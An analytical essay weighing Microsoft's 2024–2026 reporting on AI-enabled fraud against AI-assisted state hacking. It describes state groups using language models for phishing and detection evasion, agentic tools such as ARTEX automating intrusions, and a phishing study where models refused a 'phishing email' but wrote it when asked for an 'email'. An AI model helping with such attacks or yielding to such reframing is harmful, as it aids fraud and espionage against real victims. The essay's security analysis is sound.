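# Microsoft's reporting on AI-powered fraud and state hackers: which does it treat as the larger present harm?

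## What Microsoft publishes and what it is able to see

Since February 2024, Microsoft has published regular accounts of how criminals and state hackers use artificial intelligence (AI). These accounts bear on whether AI currently does more harm through fraud or through state hacking, a question for anyone dividing up a security budget. Microsoft came close to answering it in October 2025. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) called state hackers a serious and persistent threat, but said that criminals seeking profit were behind most of the immediate attacks on organisations. That comparison covers all attacks, whether or not they used AI, and concerns their number rather than the damage they did. Whether it also holds for attacks that use AI depends on what Microsoft can observe, and it observes some things much better than others.

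A threat actor is a person or group that attacks or tries to attack computer systems or the people who use them. A state actor, which Microsoft calls a "nation-state actor", is a threat actor that works for a government or takes direction from one. AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which AI produces or runs part of the deceit, such as the text, a cloned voice, a face, a website, or sometimes a whole fake identity. The AI is often a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text and code on request.

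Criminals and state actors share many methods. Both rely on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information, money or access. Phishing is social engineering through messages that appear to come from a trusted sender, and spear phishing targets a chosen person. In business email compromise, the attacker takes over or imitates a work email account, usually to divert a payment or steal data. Extortion is a demand for money under threat, for instance a threat to publish stolen files or to leave files locked by ransomware, a type of malicious software. Influence operations, by contrast, are covert campaigns to shift public opinion, often run by states.

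### The publications

Microsoft's reporting on AI begins with *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, published on 14 February 2024. This joint research with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how five groups of state hackers had tried out LLMs, largely during 2023. Its stated objective was the safe and responsible use of such models. On the same day, Microsoft released issue 6 of its security bulletin, Cyber Signals, which covered the same five groups.

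The Digital Defense Report is older and broader. Microsoft has published it every autumn since 2020, and it replaced a series that goes back to 2008 in Microsoft's archive. In the 15 October 2024 edition, Microsoft set out to survey state groups and criminals and to examine the growing effect of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025), published on 16 April 2025, is devoted to fraud. It covers the twelve months from April 2024 and describes AI-powered scams and the company's work against them. The next Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025), followed on 16 October and covers July 2024 to June 2025. It surveys threats in general and gives advice to the people who run organisations' security.

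Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft* (2026), a study of how threat actors use AI at each stage of an attack, from choosing a target to using stolen data, on 6 March 2026. It does not specify a fixed period and draws many of its examples from North Korean groups. Microsoft warns that these examples do not cover every technique or threat actor. The latest Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026), came out on 1 October 2026 and covers July 2025 to June 2026. It is again a general survey, but the main AI section now opens the body of the report, on page 9, whereas it started on page 52 of the 2025 edition.

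The subject of each publication was partly an editorial choice, so neither is a measure of which harm is larger. A reader would think of AI misuse as a matter for intelligence services after reading only the February 2024 research, but would think of fake shops and fake recruiters after reading only the April 2025 bulletin.

### Where the data come from

The February 2024 research and much of the March 2026 study are based on tracking known groups. In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state actors and 50 ransomware groups. For the joint research with OpenAI, Microsoft's analysts started from infrastructure they had already tied to such groups. They shared this information with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its own platform, and the accounts involved lost access.

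That procedure finds people Microsoft was already watching, so it misses newcomers and small-time swindlers who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email. OpenAI cannot see what a group does with another company's model or with one the group runs on its own machines. Microsoft also described the five groups as a sample, chosen to illustrate techniques that defenders should track. So the fact that all five worked for states is weak evidence about how much fraudsters were using the same tools at the time.

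Microsoft also warns customers when it finds that a state actor is targeting their accounts or has already compromised them, and it has used counts of these warnings in its figures on which countries and industries states target. The counts exclude anyone who is not a customer and any intrusion that Microsoft misses or cannot attribute to a government. Because the warnings cover only state actors, they provide no comparable figure for fraud.

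Microsoft bases its breakdown of attacks by motive on incident response engagements, in which an organisation calls in Microsoft's specialists to deal with an intrusion. It includes only those in which the team could work out what the attacker wanted. These engagements are probably the most closely investigated cases in Microsoft's reporting, yet in a fifth of them the team did not identify how the attacker got in.

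These figures include only victims who called Microsoft for help. They leave out the pensioner who sent her savings to a fake investment site, the small firm that hired somebody local, and, most likely, the ministry whose mail a foreign service has been reading unnoticed for two years. A company knows at once when its files are locked, but the victim of competent espionage may never find out. The engagements therefore probably undercount both consumer fraud and spying, and they don't show which they undercount more.

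Email and sign-in records cover far more people. Microsoft screens messages for phishing and malicious software, and checks login attempts for signs of an intruder. But much fraud reaches people through other channels. In its advice to job seekers, Microsoft warns of recruiters who want to talk by text message, by WhatsApp or from a private Gmail address, all of which other companies run.

The anti-fraud teams count what they stop on Microsoft's own services. In the year to April 2025 they rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become a Microsoft partner and blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour. The best-known figure is USD 4 billion of fraud attempts thwarted, which Microsoft defines in a closing note as the total of attempts against itself and its customers, both consumers and businesses. This is an estimate of the value of the attempts Microsoft stopped, so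 it excludes the money people lost to scams that got through or never touched a Microsoft service.

The note does not restrict the total to AI-enabled fraud either. The same issue describes criminals who posed as IT support and talked victims into granting remote access to their computers. Microsoft observed no AI in those attacks.

It is hard to tell from the receiving end of an attack whether AI was used, and this affects every one of these sources. A phishing email drafted by a model reaches the filter looking like any other well-written email. Microsoft can learn that AI was used from an AI company that checks its own accounts, or from traces the attackers leave. In the March 2026 study, for example, Microsoft pointed to tick-mark emojis and chatty comments in a North Korean group's malicious code, and to one AI-generated face that appeared, slightly altered, under several applicants'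 names. Without such traces, Microsoft has to guess. When identity-based attacks (attacks on accounts and log-ins) rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, it wrote that the rise "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI, and sign-in records can hardly support a firmer claim.

The 2026 edition adds records from AI systems that customers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's November summary (2026), these mostly register attacks on AI, in which somebody feeds a model malicious links or tries to get round its safety rules. They do not show how often criminals or states use AI against people.

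### Why a hundred trillion signals are not a sample

Microsoft states how much data it records at the front of each Digital Defense Report. A signal here is a piece of security data from a device, an account or a cloud service, and most signals are presumably harmless. The daily figures from the 2025 and 2026 editions follow.

| Per day | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Security signals processed | over 100 trillion | over 165 trillion |
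| Emails screened | 5 billion | 5.2 billion |
| Identity risk detections | 38 million | 31 million |
| New malicious files blocked | 4.5 million | 4.7 million |

Signals rose by roughly 65%, identity detections fell by nearly a fifth, and the other two counts barely changed. These figures don't directly measure changes in the threat, because the counts depend on how many customers Microsoft has, how many sensors it runs and how it sets its alert rules, as well as on what attackers do.

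Even a count of genuine attacks is a poor guide to harm. Between April and June 2025, more than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft recorded were crude password guessing, in which software tries one password after another, or a few common passwords across many accounts. Guessing is so common because it takes little effort. Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code or a key) is good at stopping it, and Microsoft says this blocks over 99% of unauthorised attempts. The theft of login tokens, which lets an intruder skip the password, made up about 2.4% of the total but may well do more harm per attempt.

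At the other extreme, ransomware hit a global shipping company in February 2025, and defensive software stopped the encryption of its files one minute and eight seconds after it began. Microsoft believes that even a few hours of downtime at the company would have hurt trade around the world, but the attack counts as only one incident in a table of incidents.

The 2025 edition ranks the countries where Microsoft's customers most often suffer attacks, with the United States first, at 24.8%, and the United Kingdom second, at 5.6%. Part of the American lead must come from where Microsoft has its customers. A representative sample would draw at random from everyone whom fraud or state hacking could hurt, and would record what each of them lost. Microsoft's records start from its own customers and mostly count events, so more records of the same kind would make the figures more precise but not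 more representative.

Microsoft's view is unusually wide for a single company. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) calls the Digital Defense Report unique because it covers both business services, such as Azure and Microsoft 365, and consumer ones, such as Xbox and Bing. Microsoft claims an "unparalleled perspective", though in the 2025 edition it concedes a few lines later that no single organisation can see everything.

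### How Microsoft names the groups

Since April 2023, Microsoft has named threat actors after weather. The second word of a name gives the country or the motive: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, and Tempest for financially motivated groups. The first word only distinguishes one group from another. Forest Blizzard is the Russian military intelligence unit that other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a temporary label for a group Microsoft has not yet classified, although some groups keep the number afterwards. Storm-1811, the gang behind the fake IT support calls, still has its number, though Microsoft's current list already marks it as financially motivated.

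Microsoft classifies a group as a state actor if it works for a state, whether its purpose is espionage, revenge or money. This affects any comparison of fraud with state hacking. Microsoft counts North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities as state actors, though they also defraud their employers. They would fall under state hacking in a tally by type of actor, but under fraud in a tally by type of harm.

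The named actors on Microsoft's published list are also mostly state groups. The list has about 35 state-backed Typhoons and 15 financially motivated Tempests, though other financially motivated groups have Storm numbers instead of names. This is probably partly because intelligence units last for years, which makes them more useful to study than short-lived scam rings. The list also covers only some states. Microsoft has reserved family names for American and British state actors (Tornado and Fog), but it lists no groups under either.

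### Microsoft's interests

Microsoft sells security products, so it gains when its readers are worried, and it recommends those products in the same publications that describe the threats. In its bulletin on fraud, Microsoft recommends the Edge browser, Defender and Remote Help. The guidance in its March 2026 study lists many Microsoft tools, some of them new. Alongside its February 2024 findings, Microsoft reported that users of its Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, were 44% more accurate and 26% faster.

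Microsoft also sells AI and has been a partner of OpenAI, which Bajak (2024) called its "business partner" when covering their joint research for the Associated Press. This gives Microsoft a reason to present AI misuse as real but under control. The 2024 research has a similar tone, with attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool" and Microsoft shutting down their accounts. The company promised then to tell the public about threat actors' use of AI that it detects in its systems "as appropriate", so it decides what to publish.

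Microsoft's commercial interests do not obviously favour either answer, since fear of fraud and fear of state hackers both help sell security software. Their influence is easier to see in what the company chooses to measure. Its fraud bulletin gives a dollar value for the attempts Microsoft stopped but not for those it missed.

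## The case for state hackers as the larger danger

Microsoft puts no dollar value on state hacking. The case for ranking it above fraud rests instead on how much damage a single success can do. States pick targets for their strategic value, such as a defence contractor or a telephone network, and their hackers try to stay inside undetected. A government may not learn that its radar specifications were stolen until it is at war, whereas a defrauded company usually notices the missing money eventually.

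All of this was true before LLMs existed, so an argument about AI also needs evidence that AI has made state hackers more capable. Microsoft's evidence was thin in February 2024 but considerably stronger by autumn 2026.

### Five groups in February 2024

The joint research with OpenAI covered only OpenAI's models and groups that Microsoft was already tracking. Microsoft tells such groups apart by the servers they run and the identities they invent. The findings describe what each group asked the models to do.

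Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, made the most obviously strategic requests. It asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the fighting in Ukraine. Microsoft describes the satellite questions as attempts to learn about the equipment, and that knowledge would be more useful to an army than to someone breaking into a network. Forest Blizzard also wanted help with simple scripts for tasks such as handling files.

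Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, had spent 2023 writing to experts on North Korea while posing as universities and charities, hoping they would reply with their views on foreign policy. It used LLMs to find more such experts and think tanks, and to draft text that Microsoft thought was probably for spear phishing. It also asked the LLMs about publicly known software flaws, including one in a Microsoft support tool.

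Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails. One was made to look like it came from an international development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The group also asked for programming help and for ways to avoid detection on a machine it had broken into.

Two of the five groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon targets governments, universities and the oil and gas industry, mostly in Asia, along with people abroad who oppose China's policies. It used LLMs for scripting, translation and learning about security tools, and some of its requests were typical of an intruder already inside a network. Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of attacking American defence contractors, used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, well-known people, regional politics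 and other hacking groups. When it requested code that looked malicious, the model refused.

Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attack that used the models they monitored closely, and no particularly novel technique. Microsoft called what it saw "early-stage, incremental moves" and reported that all five groups had lost their accounts. The evidence consists of the groups' requests to the models, so it doesn't show whether anyone sent the emails or ran the code.

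Microsoft published four principles with the research, covering the state hackers, organised manipulators of opinion and criminal syndicates it tracks. The first commits Microsoft to act when it finds one of these groups using its AI services, for example by closing accounts or limiting access. The second commits it to promptly notify another AI provider when it finds such a group using that provider's systems, and to share the relevant data. Under the third, it will exchange information regularly with others in the field, and under the fourth, it will report publicly on misuse and its response. The second principle partly covers other companies' models, but Microsoft can only pass on what it detects from outside.

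Microsoft's February 2024 reporting is mostly useful as a baseline for the case that state hackers are the larger danger. It describes intelligence services trying out a new tool, with no known victim.

### Propaganda before break-ins

Influence operations were the first area where Microsoft measured a large change. Its autumn 2024 Digital Defense Report still described experiments, in which groups linked to China preferred AI-made images and groups linked to Russia worked more with AI audio, and said Microsoft had not seen this content sway audiences.

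A year later, Microsoft published a chart of AI-made content from state adversaries, covering January 2023 to July 2025. California Insider's *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China* reports that Microsoft identified more than 200 instances in July 2025. That was more than four times the July 2024 number and more than ten times the July 2023 number, so the earlier counts were very roughly 50 and 20.

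The chart shows a clear rise, but it is a weak measure of harm. It starts from a very low base, in a period when AI-made content was spreading everywhere, and part of the rise could come from Microsoft looking harder. The same report called AI-assisted operations "easier to scale, more effective, and harder to trace". A count of instances supports only the claim about scale. If the operations are harder to trace, the chart probably understates the growth, because Microsoft can count only what it recognises. The chart also doesn't measure effectiveness, since two hundred fake videos that nobody watched would count the same as two hundred that changed an election.

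Propaganda can still do damage without persuading anyone of anything in particular. CRN Asia's *Japan and India seeing highest cybercrime activity in APAC* summarises the 2025 report as describing states that flood the information space with synthetic media to desensitise audiences and exhaust detection systems. In the 2026 edition, Microsoft goes further and argues that as real and synthetic content become harder to tell apart, people can become both easier to manipulate and less willing to believe legitimate sources. This mechanism seems plausible to me, as it would to most readers of war news, but Microsoft gives no measurement of lost trust, and its warning is about synthetic content in general, whoever makes it.

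On state break-ins, the 2025 report instead describes strategic targeting, with little about AI. Rowe, in *Digital report*, quotes its finding that the "breadth and scale" of Chinese operations stand out from those of other states, with an emphasis on espionage and on collecting proprietary information. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* notes heavier targeting that year of communications, research and academia, which hold a lot of intellectual property. So in 2025 the severe harm came from spying that still showed little sign of AI, while the visible AI use was in propaganda.

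### AI moves into the operations

The March 2026 study treated AI-powered fraud and state hacking as more alike. Microsoft distinguished AI that speeds up an attacker's work from AI that acts as a weapon itself, and found that most malicious use was still of the first kind. Attackers used models to produce text, code or media, but chose the targets and timing themselves.

Microsoft's most advanced example was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used AI coding tools to write malicious software, improve it and rebuild it in new forms. The group also used agentic tools, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human prompting, to build fake company websites, set up remote servers and test its software quickly. Microsoft called this a "fully AI-enabled workflow" for making lures. It was a large step from 2023, when Emerald Sleet used AI for drafts and coding questions,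 because AI was now involved in nearly every stage of preparing an attack.

The study also describes how attackers use AI once they are inside a network: to make sense of its layout, pick out the accounts worth taking over and summarise stolen files. Microsoft describes these uses for attackers in general, but summarising stolen files should matter a great deal to an intelligence service. An agency that has copied ten years of a ministry's correspondence still needs people who can read it, and a model that finds the forty relevant letters removes much of that work.

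Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents that run attacks by themselves, but not large-scale use. It attributed the lack of large-scale use to unreliability and operational risk, and called a wider move to agents a potential shift. It was similarly cautious about malware that queries a model while it runs. The examples were few and looked experimental.

The Digital Defense Report of October 2026 describes how quickly that changed. According to its timeline, AI helped orchestrate an espionage campaign in the autumn of 2025, models completed whole attacks in laboratories between April and June 2026, and increasingly complex autonomous attacks appeared in the real world in July.

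The espionage campaign best supports the case that state hackers are the larger danger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, discovered it and attributed it to a Chinese state group. The campaign used Anthropic's model, so Microsoft's 2024 search of OpenAI's platform could not have found this kind of activity. That is some reason to think Microsoft's own observations understate what states do with AI.

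The laboratory results measure capability. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-run organisation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a similar result in its own simulated attack, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours to complete.

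The July cases are weaker evidence that state hackers are the larger danger. The first documented one was automated ransomware extortion, a crime for profit. Microsoft adds that AI-orchestrated activity remains low in volume, and that people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions.

Microsoft wrote in the opening statement that states' cyber operations "have more reach than ever". They extend to critical infrastructure, where states steal data, carry out destructive attacks or pre-position themselves, which means gaining access now to use in a later conflict. A count of incidents can miss the danger of pre-positioning. A group that has quietly got into a water utility may cause no outage for years, but the ability to cause one is valuable to a government. Collins (2026), in *UK faces the most state-sponsored cyberattacks in Europe*, also reports from the 2026 edition that the United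 Kingdom now leads Europe in state-sponsored attacks, a finding that, like the one about reach, does not depend on AI.

Microsoft forecasts three main threats for the following year: tampering with open-source software that many organisations share, attacks on edge devices (the equipment where a private network meets the internet), and AI as a multiplier of malicious activity. States could exploit all three, but Microsoft doesn't say that they will do so more than criminals will.

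### North Korea and a shared attack tool

Later that month Microsoft published *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), its most detailed account of how far one country's hackers had adopted AI. It found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. The security news site IntelFusions reported in *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) that Microsoft placed eight groups on a four-stage scale and rated overall adoption as high.

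| Stage of adoption | Groups | An example from the research |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the workflow) | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week of June 2026 |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Onyx Sleet produced over 100 tailored phishing documents in August and September 2026 |
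| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging (experimental) | None | |

Emerald Sleet appears both here and in the February 2024 research, which allows a rough comparison over time. By October 2026 it had moved beyond drafting emails, but it was still the least advanced of the eight groups.

Much of this rests on inference, though. In the Onyx Sleet case, Microsoft found documents whose metadata showed that dozens had been created within minutes, and it judged that an AI platform had "highly likely" produced them. It also thought that Sapphire Sleet had probably used AI in an August attack on software written in the programming language Rust. These inferences are reasonable, and the one about the documents is strong because nobody types dozens of tailored documents in a few minutes, although a template and an ordinary script could do part of the work. Microsoft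 also judged that people still directed all of these operations. And much of North Korea's effort goes into raising money, including through remote workers such as Jasper Sleet's, so its groups are an imperfect example of state hackers seeking strategic advantage.

The November findings extend to China. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Faisal (2026) explains in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI Attacks* that ARTEX connects to LLMs, uses some agents to plan an attack and others to carry out the steps, and reports back to the person in charge. It appeared publicly in July 2026, and by late October Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using it without system owners' permission.

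Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have abused the tool, including the Chinese state groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. They use it to survey networks, attack login credentials and exploit web applications. In March, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI on a large scale. Six groups is still not large-scale use, but well-resourced state hackers were using an agentic tool in real operations within about four months of its release. Microsoft took North Korea's quick uptake as a sign that its groups will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear, a forecast that the record since 2024 supports reasonably well.

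The spread of such tools also weakens the remedy that Microsoft and OpenAI relied on in 2024, which was closing attackers' accounts. This works when the attacker depends on a company's service, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a downloaded model. The 2026 report estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones by only about seven months at orchestrating attacks. Account closures may therefore delay a group by some months, which is useful but much less than shutting it out.

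### Why faster spying might be worse spying

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still doubt that they matter much. Microsoft likened attackers' use of AI in 2024 to a productivity tool, and in November 2026 it still wrote that ARTEX accelerates groups' "existing workflows". Microsoft's red team, the staff who test systems by attacking them, holds that AI creates no new class of attack and only reduces the effort needed to find and use existing routes. The sceptic could argue that spies are just writing emails and code faster than they did three years ago, as office workers everywhere are.

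Speed makes even an old technique more damaging, because the attack can arrive before defenders have installed the patch. When a software company releases a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw, and every customer who has not yet installed it is exposed. Patching once a month was reasonably safe when attackers needed several weeks to exploit a new flaw, but Microsoft now puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack at under 24 hours. The number of flaws is also growing. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), the companion page to the full edition, counts nearly 40,000 published in the first half of 2026, which would roughly double the yearly total.

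State hackers who can write lures faster can reach people they would have ignored before, even without new techniques. In 2023, hackers who wanted to fool a specialist on North Korea had to study that person's work and write convincingly as a fellow scholar, so they would do this only for prominent people. If tailored documents take minutes, they can also target the specialist's assistant and the assistant's contacts. IntelFusions notes that quickly regenerated lures are also harder to block.

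I think this reply shows that ordinary productivity gains are not harmless. It does less to show that states are the larger danger, since criminals gain speed and scale from the same tools. One of the six groups on Microsoft's ARTEX list, Storm-3358, is financially motivated, and Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that the group began using ARTEX against financial organisations in October. Speed may even matter less to spies than to thieves, because a spy who plans to stay for years can take a week to get in.

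The case for ranking state hackers first therefore has to rest on severity. Espionage alone was the motive in only 4% of the incidents in Microsoft's 2025 breakdown, but the argument can still hold if the few successes are bad enough. Salt Typhoon shows how serious a success can be. Greig (2026) recalls in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that American agencies hold the group responsible for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, and that the hack allegedly gave it access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. This happened well before ARTEX existed, and the group now has that tool to automate several stages of an intrusion.

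Greig also cites press reports from November 2026 that attackers allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies. If investigators confirm that ARTEX was used and find that a state was behind the attack, this would be much stronger evidence than anything in the February 2024 research, because AI would have helped to attack a target of the highest strategic value. For now this is an allegation, and criminals also use ARTEX.

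## The case for fraud as the larger present harm

Fraud does its damage through a huge number of ordinary successes, while the case for ranking state hackers first depends on a few very damaging ones. Fraud's victims are shoppers, job seekers and the people who pay the invoices at small firms. Fraudsters try to reach them every day, though most of them will never own anything that a foreign intelligence service wants.

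AI also helps fraudsters with the most important part of their work, which is making someone believe something false. Fraud always requires this, whereas a spy can sometimes get into a network through a software flaw without deceiving anybody. Generative AI produces believable text, pictures and voices very cheaply. Microsoft's *AI-powered deception*, the April 2025 fraud issue of Cyber Signals, reports that AI has started to lower the skill that fraud requires and has made convincing content cheaper and quicker to produce.

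Criminals also use deception to commit other crimes. Defender Experts, a Microsoft team that hunts for intruders on customers' behalf, found that 47% of the attacks it reported in the year to June 2025 began with ClickFix and 35% with phishing. ClickFix is a trick in which a fake pop-up, job application or support message persuades people to paste a malicious command into their own computer. About four in five of these attacks therefore began by fooling somebody. Microsoft's incident response team traced only 28% of breaches to phishing or other social engineering, so the share depends heavily on which cases a team sees. Money was the usual motive. Extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of the incidents for which Microsoft could identify a motive, though neither is fraud.

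Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion phishing threats by email from April to June 2026, or roughly 84 million a day. That total includes phishing by states and phishing that criminals wrote without AI, so it shows how often deception reaches people's inboxes but not how much of it involved AI.

### A fake shop, a fake job and a fake help desk

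AI has cut the time a criminal needs to set up a convincing online shop from days or weeks to minutes, according to Microsoft. The AI writes the product descriptions, makes the pictures and invents the customer reviews, and it can create a whole brand with a false business history. Advertisements on social media bring in visitors. After a customer has paid, a chatbot answers complaints with scripted excuses, which delays the customer's request for the bank to reverse the payment. This delay may matter as much as the quick setup, since it can let the shop go on selling for longer.

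Microsoft's defences against fake shops mostly concern the web address. Its Edge browser warns people who mistype an address or land on one that imitates a known brand, and the fraud team looks for such imitations when somebody first creates the domain. Edge also blocks pages that show fake virus warnings. Microsoft advises shoppers against paying by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, which lack fraud protection. Address checks should work well against copies of famous shops but less well against invented brands, which have no original to resemble.

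In a job scam, the criminal takes over a real recruiter's profile or creates a fake one. The criminal uses AI to write the job advertisement, email job seekers and sometimes conduct the interview, perhaps with a deepfake (AI-made video or audio of a person). The criminal then asks for bank details, supposedly to verify the applicant, or for an advance payment for training or a background check. Microsoft wants job platforms to require employers to use multifactor authentication, and it has built an AI system to detect fake jobs on LinkedIn, which it owns. It tells applicants to watch for robotic speech, odd facial expressions and lips that lag behind the voice. That advice dates from early 2025 and will help less as deepfakes improve.

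In mid-April 2024, a gang called Storm-1811 was phoning people, posing as IT support, and persuading them to open Quick Assist, a Windows tool that lets a helper see or control a computer remotely. The gang specialises in ransomware and used the calls to gain access. Microsoft has since added a warning that users must acknowledge before they share their screen. It also blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connections a day, about one in eighteen of all attempts worldwide, and its software ends a session when it detects signs of a scam.

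Microsoft ties only one of these scams, Storm-1811's, to a named group and a date, and it observed no AI in that one. For the shop and job scams, it describes AI's role in general terms, without naming a group or counting cases. In October 2025 Microsoft added that support scammers were now using AI-modified voices, again without an example. These descriptions may well be accurate. Small swindlers come and go too quickly for anyone to track them as Microsoft tracks Forest Blizzard, so one would expect a lack of named cases even if AI-made shops were widespread. But without such cases, the argument for fraud relies on a plausible mechanism, and the Storm-1811 calls show that older methods still worked.

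### What the billions count

The USD 4 billion that Microsoft reports for April 2024 to April 2025 is fraud it blocked, rather than losses. It is unclear how much of this involved AI, and Microsoft's wording has varied. The text of the 2025 Digital Defense Report describes the blocked transactions and scams as "many likely aided by AI content", but a chart on the same page omits "likely" and calls them "many AI-enabled". Some press reports called the whole sum AI-driven. A later leaflet (Microsoft, 2026) gives the same total without connecting it to AI.

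The most cautious wording is the safest to rely on, but even it does not give AI's share of the money. "Many" refers to the number of schemes, and thousands of AI-written scams could still account for only a small part of the USD 4 billion.

Microsoft's figures for blocked fraud do not reliably show growth. In its slides for the previous year's report, Microsoft (2024) said it had rejected USD 1.58 billion in fraudulent transaction requests. The later figure is two and a half times as large, but it includes scams against Microsoft's customers as well as attempted payments, so the increase could come largely from the wider definition.

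The sign-up figures have a similar problem. The 1.6 million attempts Microsoft blocked every hour come to about 14 billion a year. But Microsoft also reported that bots made more than 90% of the 15.9 billion requests to create Microsoft accounts in the first half of 2025. That is over 14.3 billion in six months, or about 3.3 million an hour, about twice the other rate. Growth might explain part of the gap, as the periods may only partly overlap. The two figures may also count different things. For example, the first may include only attempts Microsoft blocked at sign-up, while the second may include every request it attributed to a bot.

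Neither sign-up figure measures AI use or loss. An ordinary script can fill in a form and, if Microsoft blocks it, easily try again a thousand times. Microsoft thinks many attempts probably involve synthetic details, such as AI-generated email addresses. The people behind them want free trial resources for spam and scams, or throwaway accounts for launching attacks, so a fake account is a means to later harm.

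Microsoft's 2025 fraud chapter includes one figure directly about AI, a 195% worldwide increase in the use of AI-generated identity documents. Microsoft took the figure from an article on the technology site TechRadar and gave no starting level, so the growth could be from a very small number.

Tech scams, such as fake technical support, show the strongest trend in the 2024 slides. Microsoft found that their daily traffic had risen 400% since 2022, compared with 180% for malicious software and 30% for phishing. More than 70% of the sources were active for under two hours, so they could disappear before anyone detected them. AI is clearly useful to scammers who constantly need new sites to replace ones that last two hours. But the traffic figure does not separate scams built with AI from the rest, and it starts in 2022, though ChatGPT was not released until the last few weeks of that year.

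### The phishing experiment behind the 54%

The most striking evidence that AI improves deception concerns phishing. Microsoft wrote in the 2025 report that 54% of people clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for standard attempts, and that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These figures come from an academic experiment rather than Microsoft's own records. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked on the link.

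The researchers recruited participants through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a five-dollar gift card or donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing until afterwards. They divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25.

| Group | What the group received | Clicked |
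|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam-style email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One expert-written email about research jobs, the same for everyone | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person, based on what an AI tool found about them online | 54% |
| AI with human checks | The same, with corrections by a person where needed | 56% |

Microsoft left out the human experts, and AI did no better than they did, so the comparison of 54% with 12% mainly shows that an email suited to its reader works far better than generic spam, whoever writes it. The researchers had also toned down the control email until ordinary mail programs accepted it, so it was not typical of real spam.

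The cost figures support the case for fraud better than the click rates do. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes a person to do the AI tool's job by hand for four targets, and most of that time went on looking up the target. The tool did the same work for about four cents. At that price, a criminal can afford to send a personal email to somebody with a few hundred dollars in the bank, who was never worth half an hour of a skilled fraudster's time. The human experts in the experiment saved time by sending one email to the whole group. This worked because everybody was connected to a university, and Heiding and colleagues did not expect it to work on a large and mixed audience.

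The estimate of 50 times comes from the study's economic analysis, not from observed criminal earnings. It is an upper limit for large audiences, where the saving on each email adds up. The researchers found that automation is almost always the better choice for attackers who can recover the cost of building the tool. Microsoft kept the words "up to" and "potential" when it repeated the estimate.

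With groups this small, the percentages are rough. Twelve percent is about three people, and another sample might easily have put the AI's 54% at 40% or 70%. The gap between the AI emails and the control is too big to blame on chance, but the tie with the human experts is less certain. The participants had just signed up to receive emails from strangers and had told the researchers what they worked on, which probably made them easier to fool than the public. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity, such as claiming the gift card, so the click rate among people who actually read their email may have been higher. The experiment measured only clicks, and a fraudster still has to get a password or a payout from the victim after the click.

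The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is old by now. Of these emails, 71% needed no changes to be credible and relevant, compared with a quarter of the 2023 AI emails that the researchers used for comparison. A repeat with current models would quite likely favour the AI more.

The models' refusals did little to stop any of this. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but agreed when the researchers asked for an "email". A good phishing email can look exactly like an honest one, so an AI company can't easily block phishing emails without also blocking honest ones.

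AI can also help recipients detect phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is far too few to show how often it would raise false alarms in a real inbox, where most mail is legitimate. Heiding and colleagues thought attackers' incentives would grow far more than defenders' benefits.

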